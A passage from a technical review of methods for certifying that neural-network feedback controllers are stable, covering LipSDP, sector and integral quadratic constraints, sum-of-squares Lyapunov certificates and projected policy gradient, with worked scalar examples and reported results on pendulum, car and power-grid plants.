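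For example, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is a network with two neurons and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The largest singular value of each weight matrix is $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2. With $\rho = 1$ and both multipliers equal to 1, the matrix in the LMI is $-vv^\top$ for $v = (1, -1, 1)$, which is negative semidefinite. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant.

Fazlyab and colleagues also allow multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, but this part of their lemma is wrong. Suppose between the two runs, one ReLU neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to −1. Because both inputs change by 1, the coupled inequality would require equal changes in the outputs, but the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at zero. Coupling is valid between the values of two neurons in one run, as in DeepSDP, but not between their changes across two runs. The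 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still cites the lemma for its set of multipliers. The error doesn't affect bounds computed with diagonal $T$.

A network's Lipschitz constant can be much smaller over a limited region. Hashemi and colleagues used interval bounds to compute a local bound on the constant for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Around one image, the local bound was 6.75, compared with a global bound of 14.38. Using the local bound raised the per-pixel change that provably leaves the classification unaffected from 0.028 to 0.059.

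LipSDP becomes slow for large networks. Xue and colleagues split its matrix constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy, but according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product of norms.

### Why a bound on the output does not prove stability

In their LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues suggest using the Lipschitz constant to certify closed-loop stability, since it limits the controller's gain. This can work if the plant is already stable. For $x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k)$, any policy with $f(0) = 0$ and a Lipschitz constant below 0.5 makes the state shrink at every step.

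For the unstable plant $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$, no Lipschitz bound on the policy is small enough to guarantee stability. The policy $u = 0$ has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it satisfies every such bound, yet any nonzero state grows without limit. The constant limits the size of the policy's response but not its sign, so $u = -0.8x$ and $u = 0.8x$ have the same constant, although the first multiplies the state by 0.4 at each step and the second by 2.

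Limits on the range of the next state can prove safety without proving convergence. For the one-neuron policy, the earlier calculation also works for starting states between −5 and 5, with different multipliers. It shows that the next state lies between −5 and 1, so the larger interval is invariant too. But at $x = -5$ the policy outputs 1, and the next state is $1.2 \times (-5) + 1 = -5$, so a trajectory that starts there stays there and never reaches the target.

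To prove convergence, the specification must relate the policy's output to the state that produced it. For a linear plant $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bf(x(k))$ with the target at the origin and $f(0) = 0$, Hashemi and colleagues use the Lyapunov condition itself:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ f(x) \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - \rho P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ f(x) \end{bmatrix} \le 0, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

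The inequality means that $V(x) = x^\top P x$ falls to at most $\rho$ times its previous value at each step. For a fixed $\rho$, the condition is linear in $P$, so one SDP can search for the Lyapunov function and the neurons' multipliers together. The competition's tools are faster, but they check complete specifications, so the Lyapunov function must be supplied first.

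## Proving that a trained network stabilises its plant

An engineer can train a policy freely, then use an SDP to search for a Lyapunov function that proves the policy stabilises the plant. The test depends only on the final weights and the plant model, so the policy can come from PPO, imitation of another controller, or any other method. The test adds no computation to training and does not affect its gradients, and the controller does not rely on a solver that could fail during operation. A successful test also gives the region in which the guarantee holds. This region is usually an ellipsoid, so an operator can check whether the current state lies inside it by evaluating one quadratic expression.

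The drawback is conservatism. When the test fails, the engineer can't tell whether the fault lies with the policy or with the test.

### Isolating the activation functions

Yin and colleagues start with a linear plant $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$ and a feedforward network. They collect the inputs of all neurons in a vector $v$ and the outputs in a vector $w$. Everything else in the network is linear, so one matrix $N$, built from the weights and biases, describes it:

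$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \end{bmatrix} = N \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w = \varphi(v).$$

The closed loop is now a linear system connected to a bank of scalar functions, and only these functions need quadratic constraints.

The target can be any equilibrium state $x_*$ of the closed loop. Passing $x_*$ through the network gives the equilibrium input $v_{*,i}$ and output $w_{*,i}$ of each neuron $i$. Yin and colleagues bound each neuron with what they call an offset local sector, which is centred on this equilibrium point and holds only for a limited range of inputs. For example, if a tanh neuron has an equilibrium input of 1 and its input stays between 0 and 2, its output deviation is between 0.20 and 0.76 times its input deviation. The global sector only limits this ratio to between 0 and 1.

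Write $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta w_i$ for the deviations from the resting point. While the input of neuron $i$ stays in its interval,

$$(\Delta w_i - \alpha_i \Delta v_i)(\beta_i \Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0.$$

The engineer chooses the intervals for the first layer, and interval bound propagation supplies the others.

### The decrease inequality and the containment inequality

The Lyapunov function is $V(x) = (x - x_*)^\top P (x - x_*)$. Let $R_V$ be the matrix that maps $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ to $(\Delta x, \Delta u)$, and $R_\phi$ the one that maps it to $(\Delta v, \Delta w)$. Let $S(\lambda)$ be the matrix of the weighted sum of all the sector constraints, with a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each neuron. The decrease inequality is

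$$R_V^\top \begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} R_V + R_\phi^\top S(\lambda) R_\phi \prec 0.$$

Multiplying by $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ on both sides shows that, for some $\epsilon > 0$,

$$V(x(k+1)) - V(x(k)) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\Delta w_i - \alpha_i\Delta v_i)(\beta_i\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \le -\epsilon\,\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

If the sum is nonnegative, $V$ falls. But the sum is guaranteed to be nonnegative only while every neuron's input stays in its interval, which requires the state to stay near the target. A proof that assumed the state stays near the target would be circular, because that is part of the stability it is meant to prove.

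The containment inequality removes the circularity. Let $W_i$ be row $i$ of the first weight matrix, and let the interval for that neuron's input be symmetric around $v_{*,i}$ with upper end $\bar v_i$. For every neuron in the first layer, Yin and colleagues require

$$\begin{bmatrix} (\bar v_i - v_{*,i})^2 & W_i \\ W_i^\top & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

By a Schur complement, this is equivalent to $W_i P^{-1} W_i^\top \le (\bar v_i - v_{*,i})^2$. The left side is the square of the largest deviation of the neuron's input inside the ellipsoid $V(x) \le 1$, so all the sectors are valid while the state is in the ellipsoid.

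If the state is in the ellipsoid, the sector bounds hold, so $V$ decreases and the next state is also in the ellipsoid. By induction, the ellipsoid is invariant and $V$ keeps decreasing, so the state converges to the target.

Both inequalities are linear in $P$ and the multipliers, so one SDP can find them together. Minimising the trace of $P$ favours a large ellipsoid. The intervals must be fixed beforehand. Wider intervals leave more room for the ellipsoid but loosen the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of widths and keeping the one that gives the largest region. They also cover policies that receive measurements $y = Cx$ instead of the full state, by replacing the first weight matrix $W^1$ with $W^1C$.

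### An example in which the test is exact

Let the policy $u = -0.8\tanh(x)$ control the scalar plant $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$. The network has one neuron, with input $x$ and output $w = \tanh(x)$. The global sector from 0 to 1 cannot certify stability, because it also allows a neuron whose output is always zero, and the state would then grow by 20% at every step.

For $|x| \le v$, the ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ lies between $\alpha = \tanh(v)/v$ and 1. Each step multiplies the state by 1.2 minus 0.8 times this ratio, which is less than 1 exactly when the ratio exceeds 0.25. Take $v = 1.915$, for which $\alpha = 0.5$. With $V = x^2$ and a multiplier of 1.28, the terms in $xw$ cancel:

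$$V(x(k+1)) - V(x(k)) + 1.28\,(w - 0.5x)(x - w) = -0.2x^2 - 0.64w^2.$$

The right side is negative for every nonzero $x$, so the decrease inequality holds. The S-procedure is lossless for a single neuron, so a suitable multiplier exists whenever $\tanh(v)/v > 0.25$, which is true for every $v$ below about 3.997. The containment inequality reduces to $P \ge 1/v^2$, and choosing $P = 1/v^2$ makes the ellipsoid the whole interval $|x| \le v$.

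That is also the true region of attraction. At $x \approx 3.997$ the policy exactly cancels the plant's growth, so the state stays constant. From any larger value, the state diverges.

Without the containment inequality, the same loop could be certified as stable in a region where it diverges. For $v = 1$, the decrease inequality has a solution with $P = 1$ and also one with $P = 0.01$, because $P$ and the multiplier can be scaled together. The ellipsoid for $P = 0.01$ is $|x| \le 10$, but from $x = 5$ the next state is 5.2 and the loop diverges. The containment inequality rules out this solution by requiring $P \ge 1$.

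### Why more neurons make the test inexact

The same policy can be written with two neurons as

$$u = -2.4\tanh(x) + 1.6\tanh(x).$$

Its behaviour is unchanged, but the test now bounds each neuron separately. It must allow for the neuron with weight $-2.4$ outputting $\alpha x$ while the other outputs $x$, although both receive the same input. The state would then be multiplied by $2.8 - 2.4\alpha$, which is below 1 only if $\alpha > 0.75$. A proof that uses only these sector bounds therefore cannot certify more than $|x| < 1.03$, about a quarter of the true region.

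Here, the inequality that couples pairs of neurons would remove the conservatism, because it forces equal outputs for equal inputs. In a trained network, the neurons' inputs are related in more complex ways, which constraints on pairs capture only partly. The analysis is more conservative for deeper networks, because interval bound propagation overestimates the ranges in later layers. Using an ellipsoid to estimate the region of attraction adds further conservatism, since the ellipsoid has to fit between the limits on every first-layer neuron, while the true region can have any shape.

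### Plants with unknown parts

The two inequalities assume an exactly known linear plant. Yin and colleagues relax this assumption by splitting the plant into a known linear part and a perturbation $\Delta$, which receives a signal $p$ from the linear part and returns a signal $q$. The perturbation can represent a nonlinearity, an actuator limit, a time delay or dynamics missing from the model.

A constraint at each time step cannot describe a delay. Suppose that $q(k) = 0.1\,p(k-1)$, and that $p$ is zero before the start. One might try to limit the size of $q$ by $0.01\,p(k)^2 - q(k)^2 \ge 0$, but this fails when $p$ drops to zero, because $q$ still carries the previous value. The sum over time works:

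$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \big(0.01\,p(k)^2 - q(k)^2\big) = 0.01\,p(N)^2 \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } N.$$

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) generalises this. A linear filter, used only in the proof, takes $p$ and $q$ as inputs and produces a signal $r$. For a suitable matrix $M$, the constraint is that $\sum_{k=0}^{N} r(k)^\top M r(k) \ge 0$ for every $N$. The filter's internal state $\psi$ allows the constraint to relate values of $p$ and $q$ at different time steps, which a constraint on single steps cannot do.

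The Lyapunov function now depends on both $x$ and $\psi$, and the decrease inequality gains the term $r^\top M r$. Since this term can be negative at some steps, $V$ may rise for a while. Summing from the start shows that it never exceeds its initial value:

$$V(N+1) \le V(0) - \epsilon\sum_{k=0}^{N}\big(\|x(k)\|^2 + \|\psi(k)\|^2\big).$$

The extended state therefore stays in the ellipsoid, so the neurons' sector bounds remain valid. The sum is at most $V(0)/\epsilon$ for any $N$, so the state converges. The filter starts at zero, so the certified starting states of the plant are the slice of the ellipsoid where $\psi = 0$.

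IQCs can also describe the neurons better. Sector bounds ignore the fact that a neuron applies the same function at every time step. The off-by-one constraint uses this fact by linking successive steps. For a neuron with slopes between 0 and 1 that outputs zero for an input of zero, it is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} w(k)\Big[\big(v(k) - w(k)\big) - \big(v(k-1) - w(k-1)\big)\Big] \ge 0,$$

where $v(-1) = w(-1) = 0$. Consider a neuron whose input is 1 at two successive steps but whose output goes from 0 to 1. The sector bound allows this, since both outputs lie between 0 and the input. The off-by-one sum is $0 + 1 \times (0 - 1) = -1$, so the constraint excludes it. The drawback is that the filter needs one state variable per neuron, so the matrix $P$ becomes much larger and the SDP slower.

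### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants. Both policies had two layers of 32 tanh neurons and were trained with a policy-gradient method and a time step of 0.02 seconds. During training, actions were drawn at random around the network's output, but the certified controller applies the output directly, without the random variation.

The first plant is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kilograms, a length of 0.5 metres and a torque limit of 0.7 newton metres. Gravity acts through $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright. Yin and colleagues put $\theta$ into the linear part and treat the difference $\theta - \sin\theta$ as the perturbation. For angles up to 0.73 radians, this difference lies between 0 and $0.087\,\theta$, and its slope is between 0 and 0.2548. They also describe the torque limit by a sector. Solving the SDP gave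 an ellipse of angles and angular velocities from which the pendulum provably returns to upright.

The ellipse can't extend beyond 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees) because the constraints on the perturbation are only valid up to that angle. For comparison, gravity overpowers the motor beyond about 72 degrees, so no controller could bring the pendulum back from rest at a larger angle.

The second plant is a car that travels at 28 metres per second and must stay parallel to the lane edge at a set distance. Its four state variables are the distance error, the heading error and their rates of change. The steering angle is limited to 30 degrees, and the analysis allows for an unknown linear actuator error with a gain of up to 0.1. Training used random road curvature, but the certificate applies only to a straight road.

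On this plant, Yin and colleagues ran the test with sector bounds alone and then added the off-by-one constraints. The trace of the matrix that defines the certified ellipsoid fell from 4.4 to 2.9, and the determinant of its inverse rose from $3.2 \times 10^5$ to $1.1 \times 10^6$. The ellipsoid's volume grows with the square root of this determinant, so the region became about 1.9 times as large, not 3.4 times as it would if the volume were proportional to the determinant, as they state. With sector bounds alone, the SDP had a solution only while the first-layer inputs stayed within 0.67 of zero. The off-by-one constraints raised this limit to 1.4.

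These results show that the method can certify policies trained by reinforcement learning, even when the training did nothing to make them easier to certify. For the pendulum, Yin and colleagues plot the certified ellipse with trajectories inside and outside the region of attraction, but they don't report what fraction of the true region the ellipse covers. For the car, they plot only the certified region and the limits within which the sectors are valid.

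### Safety over a finite horizon

Some tasks only require the state to avoid a forbidden region for a limited time. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2020) applies quadratic constraints to this problem. It computes a set that must contain the state after one step, uses that set as the starting set for the next step, and continues to the end of the horizon. If none of these sets touches the forbidden region, the loop is safe over that horizon.

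Under the one-neuron policy $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ from the previous section, states that start between −2 and 2 lie between −1.4 and 0.4 after one step, between −0.68 and 0.08 after two, and between −0.136 and 0.016 after three. An SDP will return these limits or slightly wider ones. Each step starts from the previous estimate, so any overestimate carries over and can grow, particularly if the plant is unstable.

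Reachable sets cover only a finite horizon, but a stability certificate can cover what happens afterwards. If the reachable set after some number of steps lies inside a certified ellipsoid, every trajectory from the starting set converges. In the example, all states are within 0.14 of zero after three steps. From there the neuron is always on and each step multiplies the state by 0.2, so the state converges to zero. The starting set can therefore be larger than any region that a quadratic Lyapunov function could certify directly.

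### Polynomial certificates

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even if its network has only one neuron. Unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time test must therefore be conservative, leaving some stable loops uncertified. This result does not establish how much a test misses on ordinary plants, and there is room to improve on sector bounds and quadratic functions.

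Detailleur and colleagues replace quadratic constraints with polynomial equations and inequalities, which define what is called a semialgebraic set. The three conditions from the previous section describe ReLU exactly, and the proof can now use them more fully than the S-procedure, which multiplies each constraint by a constant. The multipliers here are sum-of-squares polynomials, which can vary with the state, and the proof can also use products of several constraints. An SDP can search for such polynomials because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $m^\top Q m$ for a vector $m$ of monomials and some $Q \succeq 0$.

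The Lyapunov function can depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on the state. For a ReLU network, a quadratic function of both is piecewise quadratic in the state, and its formula changes where a neuron switches on or off. It therefore fits the closed-loop dynamics better than a quadratic function of the state alone, whose level sets are ellipsoids.

No polynomial equation describes tanh exactly. Detailleur and colleagues suggest training with a similar function instead,

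$$y = \frac{cx}{\sqrt{1 + (cx)^2}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. With one extra variable $s = \sqrt{x^2 + 1/c^2}$, it satisfies $s^2 = x^2 + 1/c^2$ and $sy = x$, both of which are polynomial equations. An engineer who wants a tight certificate thus has a reason to choose the activation function before training, which slightly weakens the claim that any trained network will do.

More general Lyapunov functions also introduce a new source of error. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) warns that a solution to the SDP for local stability isn't necessarily a certificate. Detailleur and colleagues illustrate this with the unstable loop $x(k+1) = 2x(k)$. The function $V(x) = \tfrac{1}{5}(x^2-4)^2$ is never negative, and for $|x| \le 0.5$ it falls by at least $x^2$ per step. But $V$ has a local maximum at the target, so it falls because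 the state is moving away.

One remedy is to allow only functions with their minimum at the target. The other is to require the region to be invariant. With an invariant region, the state stays where the decrease holds, so $V$ falls by at least $\|x(k)\|^2$ at each step. Since $V$ can't become negative, the sum of all these squares is at most $V(x(0))$, so the state converges to zero. Detailleur and colleagues use the invariance condition to enlarge the region directly. They start from a small ellipsoid obtained by linearising the loop. One SDP search then expands the region without changing its shape, and another adjusts the shape without letting the region shrink. The two alternate until further growth is negligible.

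The main test is an unstable plant with two state variables and an input between −1 and 1. No controller can stabilise it from states whose second variable has an absolute value of 2 or more. A ReLU network with two layers of five neurons learned from 62,500 samples to imitate a model predictive controller, and two extra neurons enforced the input limit. After seven rounds, the certified region was smaller than the set of states that the predictive controller can handle, but it included some states outside that set.

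Detailleur and colleagues did not test quadratic constraints on the same loop, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The argument for their method is that it describes the neurons exactly and allows a larger family of Lyapunov functions. It also requires considerable computation. The SDP describes the network at two successive time steps, which involves about 30 variables even for this small network. A general sixth-order polynomial in 30 variables needs a matrix with more than 5,000 rows, so Detailleur and colleagues had to select a small part of the possible terms.

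Numerical precision also matters. If a positive semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, every other entry in that row must also be zero, but the matrix that Detailleur and colleagues print for their final region has entries of up to about $10^{-5}$ in such a row. These are presumably solver errors, and a strict proof would have to remove them and check the inequalities again. The same applies to any certificate from a numerical SDP solver, including those of Yin and colleagues.

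### Tighter constraints for ReLU networks

Another way to reduce conservatism is to keep the quadratic Lyapunov function and describe the neurons' behaviour over time more precisely. The off-by-one constraint holds for any activation function with bounded slope. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive stronger constraints that hold only for ReLU.

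They follow from the same three conditions. For every ReLU neuron at every time step, both $w$ and $w - v$ are nonnegative, and at least one of them is zero. The product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative, so for any neurons $i$ and $j$ and any times $k$ and $l$,

$$w_i(k)\,w_j(l) \ge 0, \qquad w_i(k)\big(w_j(l) - v_j(l)\big) \ge 0, \qquad \big(w_i(k) - v_i(k)\big)\big(w_j(l) - v_j(l)\big) \ge 0.$$

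A filter that stores the last $N$ steps gives the SDP all these products, each with its own multiplier. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that the resulting family includes the corresponding constraints for functions with slopes between 0 and 1, and that increasing $N$ never worsens the best bound.

They tested the constraints on a small recurrent system with two ReLU neurons by bounding the gain from disturbance to output. This gain is the largest possible ratio of the output's size to the disturbance's size, where a signal's size is the square root of its sum of squares over time. A finite bound also proves that the loop is globally stable. The methods labelled "lifted" in the table use constraints without memory but treat several time steps as one.

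| Upper bound on the gain | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU constraints with memory | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU constraints, lifted | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope constraints with memory | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope constraints, lifted | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

At $N = 3$, the new bound was a third lower than the best one from slope constraints. In this system, a positive pulse on one of the disturbance inputs reaches the output at full size in the same step, so the true gain is at least 1 and the new bound exceeds it by at most 14 per cent. The SDP took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.8 for slope constraints.

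The example has only two neurons, and the number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons, so it is little evidence of how the method would work on policies of ordinary size. The result also concerns global stability, which no policy can give an unstable linear plant with limited inputs, because far enough from the target the plant's growth exceeds what the actuators can counteract. For such plants the constraints would have to be combined with local ones, as in the work of Yin and colleagues. Vahedi Noori and colleagues do not attempt this.

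### A cheaper test for positive plants

Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024) accept a cruder bound in exchange for speed. In *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, they bound the whole network at once. Their method applies to positive plants, whose state variables, such as concentrations or populations, never become negative. For a network with tanh or ReLU neurons and no biases, let $\Gamma$ be the product of the entrywise absolute values of the weight matrices. The network's output then lies between $-\Gamma y$ and $\Gamma y$ for nonnegative measurements $y$.

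A plant $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with measurements $y = Cx$, where $B$ and $C$ have no negative entries, is globally exponentially stable under the network's control if $A - B\Gamma C$ has no negative off-diagonal entries and every eigenvalue of $A + B\Gamma C$ has a negative real part. Checking these conditions doesn't require an SDP, so the method can handle large networks. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) also studies positive plants and uses quadratic Lyapunov functions to estimate their regions of attraction.

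With the symmetric bound, however, the two checks can succeed only if the plant is already stable without control, because adding the nonnegative matrix $B\Gamma C$ to $A$ can't move the rightmost eigenvalue to the left. The test of Montazeri Hedesh and Siami can therefore show that a network does not destabilise a stable plant, but, like a Lipschitz bound, it can't certify a network that stabilises an unstable plant.

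## Keeping every training step inside a certified set of weights

If a network fails a certification test after training, the engineer has no certificate and no guidance on which weights to change. The engineer can instead impose the matrix inequality during learning, so that every update ends at weights for which a certificate exists.

Learning on a physical plant is another reason to keep every training step inside the certified set. Training produces hundreds of intermediate policies, each of which controls the plant while the algorithm collects data, and a single unstable one could wreck the equipment. This matters much less in simulation, where a crash does no damage. The drawbacks are that training can reach only policies that the test can certify, and that each update may require solving an SDP.

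### Limits on the weights and on the slopes

Kretchmar, Young and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with IQCs in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control with Static and Dynamic Stability* (2001). Their network worked in parallel with a robust controller, and an IQC test limited how far the network's weights could move. "Static" stability means stability with fixed weights, and "dynamic" stability means stability while the weights change as the plant runs. Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007) applied the idea to recurrent networks, which have internal memory. Their test gives a range for each weight, so the certified set is a box around the current weights.

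The scalar plant $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$ with the policy $u = -k\tanh(x)$ has one weight, the gain $k$. For $|x| \le 2$, the ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ lies between 0.482 and 1, and each step multiplies the state by 1.2 minus $k$ times this ratio. The function $V = x^2$ therefore decreases for all these states if $k$ is between about 0.415 and 2.2. The largest symmetric box around $k = 0.8$ runs from 0.415 to 1.185. The same $V$ works for every gain in the box, so the loop stays stable even if the gain changes at every time step.

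A box fits the set of stabilising weights poorly when there are many weights. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) object that the earlier work on recurrent networks allowed only conservative updates close to the previous weights. The earlier work also assumed a known reward function.

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, limit the policy's partial derivatives instead. For each output $i$ and measurement $j$, they require

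$$\underline{\xi}_{ij} \le \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial y_j} \le \overline{\xi}_{ij},$$

and an SDP checks whether these limits guarantee a finite gain from input to output, known as the $L_2$ gain. The theorem also covers policies that change over time, as long as they always respect the limits, so learning can continue while the plant runs.

Separate upper and lower limits on a policy's slope preserve the sign of its response, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits only the size. For the plant $\dot x = -x + u$, any policy with $\pi(0) = 0$ and slopes between −10 and 0.9 is stable, because $V = x^2$ then falls at a rate of at least $0.2x^2$. A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant alone would require that constant to be below 1.

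During training, Jin and Lavaei enforce a Lipschitz bound. If the network's Lipschitz constant $l$ exceeds the certified value $l^\circ$, they multiply the weight matrix of each of the $n$ layers by $(l^\circ/l)^{1/n}$. For a three-layer network with $l = 8$ and $l^\circ = 1$, this halves every weight. The rescaling takes very little computation, but it pushes the policy towards zero output, which is safe only if the plant is stable without control. Jin and Lavaei assume that the linear part of the plant is stable and that the exploration noise has finite total energy, so the noise has to fade out over time.

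### Why the stabilising weights are not a convex set

Moving an update back to the nearest certified weights is a tractable problem if the certified set is convex. The set of all stabilising weights usually isn't, even for linear controllers. Take a plant with two state variables and two inputs, $x(k+1) = u(k)$, and the feedback gains

$$K_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

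Each of the two gains brings every state to zero in two steps. Their average gives a closed loop with eigenvalues of 1.5 and −1.5, which diverges. The set of stabilising gains is therefore not convex. The solution set of a linear matrix inequality (LMI) is always convex, so no LMI in the gains can describe exactly the set of stabilising gains.

Gu and colleagues study plants whose state is only partly measured. A sensor may report a pendulum's angle but not its speed, so the policy needs memory to infer the speed from successive angles. Their controller is a recurrent network with a hidden state $\xi$. One weight matrix $\theta$ describes everything in it except the activation functions:

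$$\begin{bmatrix} \xi(k+1) \\ u(k) \\ v(k) \end{bmatrix} = \theta \begin{bmatrix} \xi(k) \\ w(k) \\ y(k) \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w(k) = \varphi(v(k)).$$

As in the previous section, $y$ contains the measurements, and $v$ and $w$ contain the neurons' inputs and outputs. We write $\theta_{uy}$ for the block of $\theta$ that maps $y$ to $u$, and name the other blocks similarly. The block $\theta_{vw}$ is zero, so no neuron feeds another within a time step. Training adjusts all the other blocks.

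The first step is a loop transformation. If a neuron lies in the sector from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, write its output as

$$w = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}\,v + \frac{\beta - \alpha}{2}\,z.$$

The first term is the middle line of the sector, and it moves into the linear part of the controller. The remainder $z$ satisfies $z^2 \le v^2$, which has no product of $v$ and $z$. The old and new weights determine each other, so training can use the new weights $\tilde\theta$.

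Let $\zeta$ contain the states of the plant and the controller. The closed loop is then $\zeta(k+1) = \mathcal{A}\zeta(k) + \mathcal{B}z(k)$ with $v(k) = \mathcal{C}\zeta(k)$, and all three matrices are affine in $\tilde\theta$. Collect them in one matrix $\mathcal{M}$, with $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ in the top row and $\mathcal{C}$ and 0 in the bottom row, and write $\operatorname{diag}$ for a block-diagonal matrix. The function $V = \zeta^\top P\zeta$ falls to at most $\rho^2$ times its previous value at each step if

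$$\mathcal{M}^\top \operatorname{diag}(P, \Lambda)\,\mathcal{M} \preceq \operatorname{diag}(\rho^2 P, \Lambda),$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds one positive multiplier per neuron. For fixed weights this is an LMI in $P$ and $\Lambda$. During training the weights are unknown too, and they multiply both matrices. A Schur complement separates them:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \operatorname{diag}(\rho^2 P, \Lambda) & \mathcal{M}^\top \\ \mathcal{M} & \operatorname{diag}(P^{-1}, \Lambda^{-1}) \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

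The weights no longer multiply anything, but $P$ and $\Lambda$ now appear together with their inverses, so the condition is still not an LMI.

### Replacing the inverse with a tangent

Gu and colleagues take the inverses $Q_1 = P^{-1}$ and $Q_2 = \Lambda^{-1}$ as unknowns, so the inequality now contains $Q_1^{-1}$ and $Q_2^{-1}$. For a positive number $q$, the curve $1/q$ lies above each of its tangents. The tangent at $q = 1/\bar p$ gives

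$$\frac{1}{q} \ge 2\bar p - \bar p^2 q,$$

because the difference between the two sides is $(1 - \bar p q)^2/q$. The matrix version is $Q_1^{-1} \succeq 2\bar P - \bar P Q_1 \bar P$, and the same holds for $Q_2$ with a guess $\bar\Lambda$.

Putting the tangents in place of the inverses gives an LMI in the weights, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ together. Any solution also satisfies the original inequality, because the tangents are never larger than the inverses they replace. The weights for which the LMI has a solution form a convex set $\mathcal{C}(\bar P, \bar\Lambda)$, and every controller in it is exponentially stable. Projected policy gradient then repeats three steps:

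1. Take an ordinary policy-gradient step from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta'$.
2. Solve an SDP for the weights in $\mathcal{C}(\bar P, \bar\Lambda)$ closest to $\theta'$, with a penalty on changes in $Q_1$ and $Q_2$.
3. Set $\bar P = Q_1^{-1}$ and $\bar\Lambda = Q_2^{-1}$, so that the next tangents touch the curve at the new certificate.

The SDP has a solution at every iteration if it has one at the first. The weights from step 2 satisfy the original inequality with their own certificate. After step 3, the tangents equal the inverses at that certificate, so the same weights also satisfy the new LMI. Gu and colleagues call this property recursive feasibility. They construct the first $\bar P$ with an established LMI method for linear controllers with memory, and set the first $\bar\Lambda$ to the identity matrix.

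### One projection on the scalar plant

For $u = -k\tanh(x)$ and $|x| \le 2$, the sector runs from 0.482 to 1. Its middle line has slope 0.741 and its half-width is 0.259, so the transformed loop is

$$x(k+1) = (1.2 - 0.741k)\,x(k) - 0.259k\,z(k), \qquad |z(k)| \le |x(k)|.$$

With $\rho = 1$, the exact inequality is $|1.2 - 0.741k| + 0.259k \le 1$, which again holds for gains from 0.415 to 2.2. If a gradient step lowered the gain from 0.8 to 0.3, the state would move from $x = 2$ to 2.11 and diverge. Projection onto the exact set raises the gain from 0.3 to 0.415.

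The tangent version is more cautious. Take $\bar P = 1$ and $\bar\Lambda = 0.34$, which certify the gain of 0.8. Eliminating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the LMI leaves

$$2\,|1.2 - 0.741k| + 0.259k + \frac{1}{2}\left(\bar\Lambda + \frac{(0.259k)^2}{\bar\Lambda}\right) \le 2,$$

so the certified gains run from 0.485 to 2.16. If we measure distance by the gain alone, the first projection ends at 0.485. The new certificate lowers the limit to 0.440, and the next one to 0.423. Training can therefore approach 0.415 over several updates, although no single update reaches it. The penalty on changes in $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ would make each projection stop slightly earlier.

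At the limiting gain of 0.415, a state of 2 stays at 2 forever, so an engineer would choose $\rho$ below 1. With $\rho = 0.98$, the exact range shrinks to gains between 0.456 and 2.18.

Gu and colleagues use sectors that hold for every neuron input, so they don't need to confine the state. Such a sector can't certify the scalar policy, but their controller also has linear paths, such as $\theta_{uy}\,y$, that bypass the neurons and allow it to stabilise an unstable plant. The control input can then grow in proportion to the state, so the guarantee doesn't account for actuator limits.

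### Results on six plants

Gu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a linearised pendulum, a nonlinear pendulum, a cart-pole, a pendubot (a two-link arm with a motor at only one joint), a lane-following car, and a ten-generator model of the New England power grid. The controllers measured positions or angles but not speeds. Each had 16 tanh neurons and 16 hidden states, except the grid controller, which had 20 of each. The baseline was the same network trained by policy gradient without the projection. Gu and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and used 6,000 time steps of data for each update.

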